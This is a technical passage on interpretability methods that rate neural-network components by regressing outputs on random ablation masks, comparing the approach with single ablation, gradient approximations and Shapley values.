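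How much redundancy a researcher finds also depends on the ablation value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing them from a normal run and by the effect of inserting them into a run on another prompt. The agreement between the two rankings roughly indicates how much the keep rate matters. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the rank correlation was 0.92 when the other prompt had the same two names swapped, but 0.51 when it had three random names. For the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with random names was only 0.15.

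They explain this with a bound on the interaction between a component and the rest of the network. The bound shrinks as the replacement activations get closer to the originals. A researcher who takes replacement activations from nearly identical prompts may therefore find almost additive effects in a network with many backup components.

### Masks of a fixed size

If every run keeps the same number of components, as in COAR, random masks still leave one form of collinearity. The entries of every mask add up to that number, so a component can only be added by removing another, and the regression can determine ratings only relative to one another. Plus-minus ratings in sport have the same limitation, which Rosenbaum dealt with by setting the average player's rating to zero.

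A penalty also fixes the zero point, but ridge and lasso put it in different places. Ridge penalizes the sum of squared ratings, which is smallest when the ratings average zero, while lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which is smallest when the median rating is zero. Suppose five components add 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0 to the output, and every run keeps three of them. With a very small penalty, the results are as follows.

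| | First component | Second component | Each of the other three | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge | 3.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 3.6 |
| Lasso | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both fits predict every run correctly and put the components in the same order. But ridge regression makes the second component look slightly harmful, although it helps, and makes the three idle ones look more harmful than that. The lasso puts the zero in the right place only because most components do nothing. If most of them helped a little, its ratings would be too low as well. The elastic net that Kim and colleagues use puts the zero somewhere between the mean and the median.

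Shah and colleagues define COAR as a least squares fit, which does not determine the zero point. They ran the fit with MadryLab's *fast_l1*, which its documentation describes as a solver for L1-regularized regression, or the lasso. If they kept a lasso penalty in the final fit, the median component would have a rating of about zero.

The zero point affects how one can read the ratings. Shah and colleagues interpret each rating as an estimate of how the output would change if they ablated that component. But ablating one more component changes the size of the mask, and runs with a single mask size contain no direct evidence about the effect of changing it. The error is probably small for the components that matter most. If ablating all 2,306 filters of ResNet-18 lowered the margin by 10 (an invented figure), the average filter would contribute about 0.004. Moving the zero point by that much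 would hardly affect the ratings of the top filters, but it could change the sign of many ordinary ones. Runs at a second keep rate would supply the missing evidence.

### Where collinearity returns

Components become collinear again if the researcher always ablates them together, as Shah and colleagues did with blocks of ten adjacent weight vectors in Phi-2. The ten vectors in a block would have identical columns, so the researcher can estimate only the block's total from the runs. Dividing that total by ten would rely on the same argument as giving two central defenders the same rating.

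Grouping can also help with functional redundancy. If a block contains every copy of a function, ablating the block removes them all, so the block gets full credit at any keep rate. But adjacent vectors in a weight matrix don't necessarily perform the same function, so the researcher has to know which components are interchangeable before grouping them.

Collinearity would also return if researchers replaced random masks with the natural variation in which components a network uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative feedforward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A researcher could record which experts processed each token and regress the model's accuracy on that record, without ablating anything. The router would then choose the combinations of experts, as a coach chooses lineups. The effects of experts that it usually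 selects together would be as hard to separate as those of hockey linemates, and if it always selects the same number of experts, the ratings would again lack a zero point.

The router also chooses experts according to the token. An expert that receives the hardest tokens could get a low rating even if it handles them better than any other expert would. A ridge penalty would make such ratings steadier but would not remove the bias. Sending some tokens to randomly chosen experts would remove the bias, but those experts would then process tokens unlike the ones they received in training.

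## How many ablation runs does it take?

If the effects of a network's components added up, a researcher could work out every rating exactly from one more run than there are components, as long as the masks were varied enough. But components interact, so the outputs scatter around the values that the regression predicts. This scatter makes the ratings less precise, much as luck does for basketball players' ratings. The more the components interact, the more runs it takes to rate them precisely.

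### The standard error of a rating

Suppose a researcher uses least squares to rate *N* components from *m* runs at keep rate *p*. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scatter, which is the typical gap between the network's output and the best prediction that any sum of separate ratings could make. Each rating then has a standard error of about

σ / √[(*m* − *N*) × *p*(1 − *p*)]

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a component's entry in the mask. It is largest when the component is on in half of the runs, because the regression compares runs with the component to runs without it. Subtracting *N* accounts for the other components, which are on in some of the same runs by chance and together use up about *N* runs' worth of the variation.

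The language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Kim and colleagues fitted their ratings to 8,000 of their 10,000 runs, at a keep rate of 0.25. Subtracting the number of heads from the 8,000 runs leaves 6,976, and multiplying that by 0.25 × 0.75 gives 1,308. The square root of 1,308 is about 36, so each head's rating has a standard error of about σ/36. For COAR on ResNet-50, the same calculation gives 77,280 × 0.0475, or 3,671, and a standard error of about σ/61.

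| Network | Components | Runs fitted, per input | Runs per component | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,024 | 8,000 | 7.8 | σ/36 |
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 21.7 | σ/66 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 4.4 | σ/61 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 200,000 | 2.4 | σ/75 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 200,000 | 3.1 | σ/57 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 100,000 | 1.8 | σ/33 |

These standard errors are hard to compare, because σ differs between networks and so does the size of the ratings. It is more useful to compare the standard error with a typical rating. Let *A* be the share of the output's variance that the best additive prediction explains. Then

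typical rating / standard error = √[*A*/(1 − *A*) × (*m* − *N*)/*N*]

where "typical" means the root-mean-square distance of the ratings from their average. Both teams report the correlation between predicted and actual outputs on new masks, which is related to *A* by

correlation = *A* / √[*A* + (1 − *A*) × *N*/(*m* − *N*)]

The second term under the root accounts for the small errors in *N* ratings, which add up in every prediction. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average correlation was 0.91, which implies that a typical rating is about 6 times its standard error. The ratio is about 3 for GPT-2 (correlation 0.85), about 2 for ResNet-50 (0.65), and only about 1.3 for Phi-2 (0.66). These ratios are rough because they assume plain least squares.

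With a ratio of 2, filters with unusually large ratings are still easy to find, but the ranking of the rest is mostly unreliable. Even if none of the 22,720 filters had any effect, about 1,000 would have ratings more than two standard errors from zero by chance.

### What happens with fewer runs

Shah and colleagues repeated their fits with a half, a fifth and a tenth of the runs. On ResNet-18, cutting the runs from 50,000 to 10,000 lowered the average correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65. The formula above predicts a fall to 0.63, so it describes this network fairly well.

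The small drop is somewhat misleading, however. With a correlation of 0.70 at 50,000 runs, *A* is about 0.51, so even perfect ratings would reach a correlation of only 0.72. Nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from interactions, which extra runs cannot remove. The standard error of each rating is 2.5 times as large with 10,000 runs as with 50,000, and the ratio of a typical rating to its standard error falls from about 5 to about 2. A researcher who only wants to predict outputs can therefore skip most of the runs, but one who wants to know which of two filters matters more may need all of them.

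Most of the computation comes from rating the components separately for each input. Shah and colleagues fitted a regression for every image in the test set, and the CIFAR-10 test set used with ResNet-18 has 10,000 images. At 50,000 runs per image, that is 500 million passes through the network. For the language models, they used only a sample of inputs, with 1,000 short stories for GPT-2 and 500 reading-comprehension questions for Phi-2.

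A researcher can use the same masks for every input, which avoids modifying the network again for each one, but every input still needs its own pass under every mask. With shared masks, two images that produce similar interactions will also have similar errors in their ratings, so averaging over many images removes less error than it would with separate masks.

Rating a whole task at once, as Bair and colleagues do, requires only one regression, but it still takes many model runs because each of their observations is the model's accuracy on 100 problems.

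### Single ablations and gradients

Single ablation needs one run per component plus one run of the intact network, and its scores have no sampling error if the ablation value is fixed. Kim and colleagues report that head attribution on LLaVA-1.5-7B took 0.81 hours per image on one graphics card, or about 160 hours for 200 images. That is roughly 0.3 seconds per run, so ablating all 1,024 heads one at a time would take about five minutes per image.

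Single ablation makes a different measurement, though, because it tests each head only in the intact network. A researcher could estimate a head's average effect in damaged networks without a regression by drawing random masks and running each one twice, with the head on and with it off. A budget of 10,000 runs would allow about five such pairs per head. The regression uses every fitted run to estimate every head's effect, and each head is on in about 2,000 of those runs and off in about 6,000. If components interact only in pairs, and all to a similar extent, the regression's standard error with this budget is about half that of the paired comparisons.

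The regression can take fewer runs than single ablation. On ResNet-50, single ablation needs 22,720 runs. Shah and colleagues fit the regression with 20,000, a fifth of the usual number, and still predicted the effects of new masks better than single-ablation scores did.

Gradient methods are far cheaper than either. A backward pass computes how fast the output changes as each part of the network changes slightly, and it does so for all parts at once. Attribution patching, which *AtP* tests, uses this to approximate single ablation:

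estimated effect = gradient × (replacement value − normal value)

If the replacement value comes from another input, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. If the replacement value is zero, the second forward pass is unnecessary. Shah and colleagues applied the same idea to weights as one of their baselines.

The approximation assumes that the output changes at a constant rate all the way to the replacement value. It fails, for example, when a head's attention is so concentrated on one position that a small change has no effect but a large one would. It can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because small errors in each can then exceed the net effect. The corrected version that *AtP* proposes handles cancellation with about one backward pass per layer, which still takes far less compute than thousands of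 ablations.

Even a perfect gradient approximation would only reproduce the single-ablation score, which fails to detect backups. Gradients can screen a large network with little compute for components that matter on their own or enable others, but random masks are still needed when components may be redundant.

### Fewer runs than components

As *m* falls toward *N*, the standard error grows without limit. When *m* is below *N*, infinitely many sets of ratings fit every run exactly, including some that predict new runs very badly, so a penalty is needed to choose among them.

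The lasso can succeed with few runs if most components have no effect. Suppose 5 of 1,000 components matter. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 from 1,000, and 43 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the right set. With 2,000 components, 48 would be enough. Ablation runs are less efficient than ideal questions, but the number needed also grows slowly with the number of components and roughly in proportion to the number that matter.

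*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a method for finding which training examples caused a model's prediction. Each run trains a model on a random subset of the data, so it takes much more compute than a run in component attribution. The method estimates an example's average marginal effect, which is the average change in the outcome from adding the example to a random subset of the others.

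They vary the keep rate from run to run because they do not know in advance how large a subset has to be for an example to matter. In one experiment, removing a random half of the training images did not change the prediction, and individual images made a difference only in subsets of about 10% to 50% of the data.

Mixing keep rates would normally create collinearity, because some runs include nearly every example and others include almost none. Lin and colleagues avoid this by coding each present example as 1/*p* and each absent one as −1/(1 − *p*) in a run with keep rate *p*, with both values divided by the same constant. Each column then averages zero at every keep rate, so the columns are uncorrelated and every keep rate counts equally. The same coding would let a lineup regression on a network cover several keep rates, so the ratings wouldn't depend on just one.

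Their main result bounds the total error of the lasso. If only *k* of the *N* effects are non-zero, then with high probability

√(sum of squared errors) ≤ *C* × √(*k* log *N* / *m*)

The number of runs needed for a given error is therefore proportional to *k* log *N*. The bound requires

- keep rates that stay away from 0 and 1
- at least *k*(1 + log(*N*/*k*)) runs
- a suitable penalty

A version of the bound covers cases where the other effects are small but not zero. The bound shows how the required number of runs grows but does not give an actual number, because the constant *C* has no stated value.

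In one of their experiments, they planted 50 manipulated images among 50,000 training images so that a model would misclassify any picture containing a certain mark. They then trained about 12,500 models on random subsets, or one model for every four images. On average, 97% of the images the method flagged were manipulated, and it found 54% of the 50 manipulated images. With about 18,700 models, which they made with less compute by fine-tuning the original model on each subset, it found 87%.

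To decide which effects were large enough to flag, Lin and colleagues added a dummy column for each example. They drew its entries the same way as the real ones, but the dummies had no influence on training, so any effect the lasso estimated for them was due to chance. The same method would work equally well for components and need no extra runs.

These savings depend on how many components matter. The experiment with 12,500 models used about 16 × *k* × log₂ *N* runs. At the same multiple, the lasso would need fewer runs than ResNet-50 has filters only if fewer than about 100 of the 22,720 filters mattered for a given image. That limit could be higher, because ablation lacks the randomness of training and so may need fewer runs, but contributions in large networks often seem to be spread across many components, as they are among the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

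The lasso may also remove the components that this kind of regression is supposed to credit. If each run ablates 5% of components, a component with a single backup gets only a twentieth of the rating it would have without the backup, and the lasso is likely to set that rating to zero. Small ratings caused by redundancy and by unimportance look the same in the data, so assuming sparsity is safer when each run ablates a large share of the components.

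### Did COAR use a penalty?

Shah and colleagues define COAR without a penalty, but when they tested it on ResNet-50 with a fifth of the runs, they had fewer runs than filters. Without a penalty, many different sets of ratings would then fit the data equally well. The ratings they got still predicted new runs well, so something must have selected a good solution.

The most likely explanation is a lasso penalty. The documentation for the solver they used, MadryLab's *Fast GPU-Enabled LASSO*, gives an example that fits the regression with 100 penalties, decreasing from a maximum calculated from the data towards a millionth of that maximum. It also takes a separate validation set, which a researcher could use to choose among the penalties. A solver that starts with all ratings at zero can also favour small ratings without a penalty, so the result does not prove that they used one. If they did,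 ratings near zero in COAR's output may partly reflect the penalty, and the standard errors calculated above are only approximate.

### Starting from a better guess

A researcher could also save runs by pulling each rating towards a guess from cheap measurements of the network, much as some basketball ratings use the box score. The ratings would then minimise

sum over runs of (*y* − predicted *y*)² + λ × sum over components of (rating − guess)²

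The best λ is σ²/τ², where τ is the typical distance between a guess and the true rating. Better guesses have a smaller τ, so the ratings should be pulled toward them more strongly. The guesses matter less as the number of runs grows.

A guess at the ratings has to be fairly accurate to save many ablation runs. Suppose a typical rating is as large as its standard error. Pulling the ratings towards zero then halves their average squared error. Pulling them instead towards guesses that have a correlation of 0.5 with the true ratings reduces the remaining error by only 14%, while a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 47%.

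Soccer offers an encouraging precedent. Its few goals and substitutions make ordinary plus-minus ratings very imprecise. In *Augmenting Adjusted Plus-Minus in Soccer with FIFA Ratings*, Matano, Richardson and colleagues (2018) used player ratings from the FIFA video games as starting values. Those ratings pool the opinions of thousands of scouts, coaches and season-ticket holders. The combined ratings predicted results better than either plus-minus or the FIFA ratings alone, and better separated players who usually appear together.

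For a network, direct effects are the obvious equivalent of a box score, since one run gives a value for every component. But if the ratings started from direct effects, an enabling head's rating would stay near zero when there are few runs, much as Rosenbaum's combined ratings can undervalue a screener. Single-ablation scores or gradients would be better starting guesses for enablers but just as bad for backups. Gradients computed in randomly masked networks might help with both, because a backup affects the output when the component it replaces is off.

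Ratings from earlier regressions may be a better source of guesses, because they already include indirect contributions. Kim and colleagues repeated head attribution with nine rewordings of their request to name the main object. The new ratings had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the originals, where 1 would mean that the two sets were proportional. Images of the same kind of object also tended to produce similar ratings, even when the object's size and position differed. A researcher could therefore compute ratings for a few images with many runs each and use them as guesses for the rest. This would work less well for inputs that the network processes in an unusual way, which may be the most interesting ones.

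Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, go further and learn to predict the effects of ablations. Their method, AT2, rates parts of a language model's input, such as the sentences of a document, by how much each one influenced the model's answer. The usual approach removes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the answer each time and fits a new regression for every question. AT2 instead calculates

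score of a sentence = sum over heads of (head's coefficient × attention the head pays to the sentence)

The attention weights come from the run that produced the answer, so they require almost no extra computation. The coefficients indicate how much to rely on each head, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn them once, from random ablations on a set of training examples. After that, a new question needs no ablations. They report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that run many ablations for every question, with a fraction of the computation. Averaging the attention of all heads can be quite inaccurate.

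AT2 does not rate components, and attention would probably be a poor basis for rating them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the attention an image token received and the token's contribution to the answer. But they found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and the head's rating.

A similar method for components would need other inputs, such as each component's direct effect and gradient on the given prompt. It could also fit a separate constant for each component from past ablations. These constants would matter most for backups, since an inactive backup can be distinguished from a useless component only by using earlier runs. The predictions could then be used as the guesses in the ridge objective, and a few hundred new runs would correct them.

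## Does regression beat single ablation in experiments?

Precise ratings are useful only if they match how the network behaves. Researchers have tested regression ratings by using them to predict the network's output under new ablations, and by ablating or restoring the top-rated components to see how much the output changes.

### Predicting the output under new masks

Shah and colleagues tested COAR in 2024 by drawing new random masks and predicting the network's output under each one. For each picture, they calculated the correlation between predicted and actual outputs, then averaged over many pictures.

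They tested four other methods in the same way, adding up each method's scores for the components left on. The four methods were single ablation, its gradient approximation, and two that average gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

On ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters ablated, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs. Single ablation came second with 0.34. COAR also did best on ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, at every ablation fraction tested. The table shows how COAR's correlation changed when the test masks ablated a smaller or larger share of components than the runs used for fitting.

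| Network | Share ablated in fitting | Lighter test masks | Same share | Heavier test masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 10% | – | 0.74 | 0.68 at 15% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 5% | – | 0.65 | – |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 5% | – | 0.7 | 0.6 at 10% |
| GPT-2, short stories | 2.5% | 0.89 at 1% | 0.85 | 0.83 at 5% |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 2.5% | 0.66 at 1% | 0.66 | 0.58 at 5% |

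The 0.74 for ResNet-18 is a little higher than the 0.70 in Shah and colleagues' test of smaller samples. For GPT-2, the predictions were better with 1% of components removed than with the 2.5% used for fitting, probably because components interact less when fewer of them are missing. Shah and colleagues report no other method's results for the two language models, so those rows show that a sum of separate ratings can predict a language model's output fairly well, but not that regression beats single ablation there.

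### Why this test favours regression

The main comparison uses the same kind of masks for testing as for fitting. Least squares chooses the ratings that best predict outputs under such masks, so with enough runs no other set of additive scores can predict them better. COAR was therefore almost certain to win, and the useful result is the size of its lead.

If every component has the same chance of being off, any set of scores satisfies

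correlation with the output = √*A* × correlation between the scores and the true ratings

Here the true ratings are the ones an unlimited number of runs would give, and *A* is again the share of the output's variance they explain. For ResNet-50, the formula in the previous section gives an *A* of about 0.53, so no additive scores could reach a correlation above 0.73. Dividing by 0.73 gives the following rough figures.

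| | Correlation with the output | Correlation with the true ratings |
|---|---|---|
| COAR | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Single ablation | 0.34 | 0.47 |

COAR falls short of 1 in the last column because it used a limited number of runs. Single ablation has no sampling error, so it falls short because a filter's effect in the intact ResNet-50 is a poor guide to its average effect when 5% of the filters are missing. This is a substantial finding whichever of the two effects a researcher wants to know.

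A test could just as easily favour single ablation. If the task were to predict the effect of ablating exactly one filter, single ablation would always be right, because it measures that effect directly. Shah and colleagues' results also depended on the test. They fitted ratings at two ablation fractions, and each set predicted best for masks with an ablation fraction close to its own.

### Editing a classifier

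Shah and colleagues also used the ratings to edit networks, which is a test on different ground. In one experiment they tried to make ResNet-50 forget a single class, chain-link fences, without harming the rest. They rated every filter on ten pictures of fences and 50 random pictures, then calculated

score = (average rating on fences − average rating on other pictures) / standard error of the difference

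Ablating the eight highest-scoring filters out of 22,720 cut accuracy on fences from 66% to 20%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Another experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on pictures in which half of the aeroplanes had a small blue square deliberately added in the corner, so the network learned to treat the square as a sign of an aeroplane. Adding the square to test pictures cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 filters raised accuracy on these pictures to 84% and changed accuracy on pictures without the square by no more than one percentage point. In a network that classifies hair colour, ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 47% to 85%, but lowered overall accuracy by 5%.

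The objection about matching masks does not apply to these results. Each fitting run on ResNet-50 ablated 1,136 random filters, whereas the edit for fences ablated eight chosen ones. Success was also measured differently, by accuracy across whole classes of pictures.

However, they do not show that regression is better than single ablation, because Shah and colleagues report no edits based on single-ablation scores. Such edits might have worked well, because single ablation measures effects in the intact network, and a network missing eight filters is nearly intact. The comparison would have needed less than a quarter as many runs as the regression.

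### Restoring and removing heads

Kim and colleagues did compare the two methods outside random masks. They studied ten vision–language models from four families, using 200 photographs whose main object the model named correctly. They first checked how well each regression predicted held-out runs. The average share of variance explained, *R*², ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 across models. In each family, the smallest model had the highest value. This could be because heads interact more in larger models, but larger models also tend to have more heads to rate from the same 10,000 runs, which makes the ratings less precise.

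The *R*² is open to the same objection as COAR's correlations, because the held-back masks were the same kind as those used to fit the regression. Their tests of faithfulness (restoring heads to reach 80% of the output) and completeness (removing heads to fall below 20%) are more informative.

The experiments compared the regression's ranking with three others: a random order, the amount of attention each head gives to the image, and the heads' single-ablation effects. The regression's ranking needed the fewest heads on both tests in all ten models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it also did best with thresholds other than 80% and 20%, and with sketches and clip art as well as photographs.

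An invented example shows how single ablation can do worse than regression on both tests. Suppose heads X and Y can each supply 9 points of the output, but having both on adds nothing more. Head Z independently adds 1 point, so the intact output is 10. Single ablation gives X and Y a score of 0 and Z a score of 1. A regression that ablates 75% of heads gives X and Y 6.75 each and Z 1.

| Ranking | Heads needed to restore 80% | Heads to remove to fall below 20% |
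|---|---|---|
| Regression, 75% ablated | 1 (X) | 2 (X, Y) |
| Single ablation | 2 (Z, X) | 3 (Z, X, Y) |

In this example, removing the output takes more heads than restoring it because X and Y are redundant. The real models show the same pattern. The regression's advantage depends on ablating many heads in each run. If each run ablated 5% of heads, the regression would rate X and Y at 0.45, below Z, and do no better than single ablation.

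This is the best published evidence that regression can beat single ablation at finding important components. The faithfulness test still gives regression some advantage, because most heads are off throughout, as they are in the runs used to fit the regression. But regression also did better on the completeness test, which starts from the intact network, where the single-ablation measurements were made.

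However, the evidence covers only one narrow task, in which Kim and colleagues asked the models to name an object. Their ablation cut off information from the image but left text processing intact. They caution that the findings may not carry over to tasks such as reasoning.

### Where single ablation does as well

Bair and colleagues compared their lasso regression with two forms of single ablation in language models. The simpler form ablates each head once and selects the heads whose ablation does the most damage. The other, a greedy search, finds the head whose ablation does the most damage, keeps it ablated, tests all the remaining heads again, and repeats until it has enough heads. Choosing five heads from 1,000 this way takes about 5,000 measurements of the model's accuracy.

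All three methods found heads that matter. Across Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, ablating as few as five of the heads that the lasso selected cut performance on the target task by up to 60%, with little damage to unrelated tasks. The lasso was about as accurate as single ablation but needed up to 50 times fewer measurements.

That result is consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings because the two studies had different goals. Bair and colleagues were looking for heads whose removal does great damage. Removing a head with a good backup does little damage, so their search excludes most of the components that single ablation misses. They also found that the model did poorly when they kept only the selected heads and ablated most of the others. The selected heads are therefore necessary for the task but far from sufficient, and would presumably fail a faithfulness test.

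Another recent paper uses regression mainly because it takes few runs. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), on communication between AI agents, ranks 1,152 attention heads with a lasso fitted to only 200 masks. Each mask ablates about 5% of the heads, and the lasso predicts the resulting accuracy on 100 problems. The paper calls this additive model a "ranking heuristic" and does not assume that heads act independently.

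With those settings, each head is off in about ten masks, and each pair of heads is off together in half a mask on average. The regression therefore has almost no data on what a backup does when the head it replaces is missing. It gives a fast, noisy estimate of something close to the single-ablation effect. That may be enough for the method, but a low rank in these estimates is not evidence that a head is unimportant.

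### Cheaper methods

Some recent methods rank components without ablation. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts with the unembedding column for the correct token, which is the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's logit. The method passes this direction backwards through the network, using a linear approximation of each layer on the given prompt. At each depth, the result is the direction that would raise the logit after the later layers have acted. A component's score is the dot product of its output with that direction, so the score includes indirect effects that direct logit attribution omits. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

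They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, ranking all the attention heads and MLP neurons together. As in the tests on vision–language models, they restored or ablated components in order and tracked the probability of the right token. The table gives some of their restoration scores, which summarise that probability over the whole sequence of restorations. Higher scores are better.

| Ranking | Factual prompts | Indirect-object prompts |
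|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Size of each head's activation | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Random | 27.6 | 27.5 |

Scores can exceed 100 because components that push the model away from the right answer come last in a good ranking. Until those components are restored, the model can favour the right answer more strongly than the intact model does.

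The second row, which ranks heads by activation size, gives reason to be cautious about tests of this kind. Activation size doesn't indicate whether a head supports the right token, yet this ranking beat attribution patching on both tasks and came first on the indirect-object prompts. The removal test separated the methods even less. Every method scored below 1 (lower is better), compared with about 20 for a random order. In a model this size, ablating almost any set of very active components seems to be enough to destroy the answer.

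Jantsch and colleagues included neither regression nor exact single ablation among the baselines for this test, so their results don't show which of the two ranks components better. Regression would have taken a great deal of compute, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 heads and neurons, and least squares needs more runs than components for each prompt. The results do show that regression has to beat some strong methods that need very little compute.

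In a separate check, they compared their scores for 1,024 heads with exact activation patching, which replaces one component's output at a time. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. On long prompts their method ran over 40 times as fast. But it also approximates a component's effect in an otherwise intact network, so it would miss backups too. They also expect the approximation to be less accurate where components interact strongly, which is where regression should help most.

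### Testing indirect credit directly

None of the regression experiments measures indirect credit on its own. The restoration test comes closest, because restoring a head that writes the answer achieves little if the heads that enable it are still off. But the test produces a single number, so we can't tell from it whether a ranking placed the enabling heads correctly or only included them somewhere near the top.

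Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, isolate part of the indirect effect. They subtract a component's output only from the input to later attention layers, or only from the input to later MLPs, and leave its direct contribution to the logits in place. They then measure how much worse the model predicts ordinary text.

Their method predicts this damage from an ordinary run by calculating how much each component's output changes the attention scores or neuron activations of later components. Across Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, predicted and actual damage had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. That is impressive for a method that ablates nothing, but the damage it predicts is still the effect of cutting off one component at a time.

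Chen and colleagues also tested their method on a known circuit, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. When they traced credit back from the name movers through the part of each head that determines where it attends, the enablers that steer the name movers' attention appeared in every trace, with a median rank of first. Two other documented connections appeared in at least 95% of traces. However, components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, even when the prompt no longer contained the task, so a large contribution does not prove that a component has a causal role in the task.

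For backups, the closest thing to a known answer is the set of eight backup heads documented in the same circuit. Single ablation barely beats chance at ranking them above other heads. The best method that Gong and colleagues tried on the intact network alone did only slightly better, ranking a random backup above a random other head 67% of the time. Their main comparison does not include a regression.

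One of their results also bears on the completeness test. They measured how far the output falls when the name movers are removed, first in the full model and then in a circuit with all heads outside it ablated. The two drops should be similar if the circuit includes the right backups. They compared different ways of choosing eight heads to add to the circuit, and also held each set of eight at its normal outputs to test whether those heads compensated for the missing name movers.

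| Heads added to the circuit | Difference from the full model | Output lost when the heads cannot respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – |
| Largest growth in effect | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Largest effect once the name movers are gone | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The heads in the last row matched the full model best, yet they contributed almost nothing to the repair. A set of heads can therefore do well on this type of test without being responsible for the effect being studied. The same could be true of some heads that regression ranks highly in vision–language models, where nobody knows which heads are responsible.

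The missing experiment is to run the regression on GPT-2 small and check where the eight backups rank. It would be a hard test. Suppose a backup matters only when all three name movers are off and three earlier heads that it relies on are on. The chance of this is highest when each run ablates half of the heads, but is still only 1 in 64, so the backup's rating would be 1/64 of its full contribution. If the output's standard deviation across runs is as large as that full contribution, the rating would be smaller than its standard error after 10,000 runs. After 100,000 runs it would be about 2.5 times its standard error, which is enough to raise most backups in the ranking. The actual rating could be higher, because backups respond gradually as name movers are ablated, or lower, because the seven other backups can also compensate. The model is small, with 144 heads, so 100,000 runs would be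 feasible.

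## How does it compare with Shapley values?

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a neural network, they average a component's effect over networks of every size, from all the other components off to all of them on. Single ablation tests a component only in the intact network, and a lineup regression tests it in networks that have all lost about the same share of their components.

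### Credit by order of arrival

Suppose a researcher ablates every component and then restores them one at a time in a random order. Each component gets credit for the change in the output when it is restored, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The invented network with output A × max(B, C), where A enables the other two and C is B's backup, has six possible orders.

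| Order of return | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them:

Shapley value of *i* = sum over sets *S* of other components: [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × (output with *S* and *i* on − output with only *S* on)

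Here *n* is the number of components and *s* is the number in *S*. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come back before *i*. An exact calculation needs the output under all 2ⁿ masks. This network has eight masks, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four properties, or axioms, that only Shapley values satisfy together:

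- Efficiency: the ratings add up to the total, which is the output of the intact network minus the output with everything off.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every set of others get the same rating.
- Dummy player: a component that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a researcher adds two outputs together, each component's rating for the sum is the sum of its two ratings.

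A least squares regression on independent masks also satisfies the last three, given enough runs. Only efficiency separates the two methods.

### An average over all keep rates

The link between the methods goes back to a result that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. A component's regression coefficient at keep rate *p* is its average effect when each of the others is on with probability *p*. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, restate Owen's theorem, which in the terms used here is

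Shapley value = ∫₀¹ (coefficient at keep rate *p*) d*p*

The Shapley value is the regression coefficient averaged over all keep rates from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues give a short proof. If the keep rate *p* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the number of other components that are on is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *n* − 1. The same is true when components are turned back on in a random order, because a component is equally likely to be in any position.

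In the example, A's coefficient is 2*p* − *p*², and B and C each have a coefficient of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over keep rates *p* from 0 to 1, these give 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. At a keep rate of 0.5, the coefficient equals the Banzhaf value, another rating from game theory, which weights every set of other components equally. At a keep rate of 1, the coefficient is the effect of ablating the component alone.

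| Rating | Keep rate | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Regression | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Regression | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Inserting one component alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Average from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |

(The sums use unrounded ratings.)

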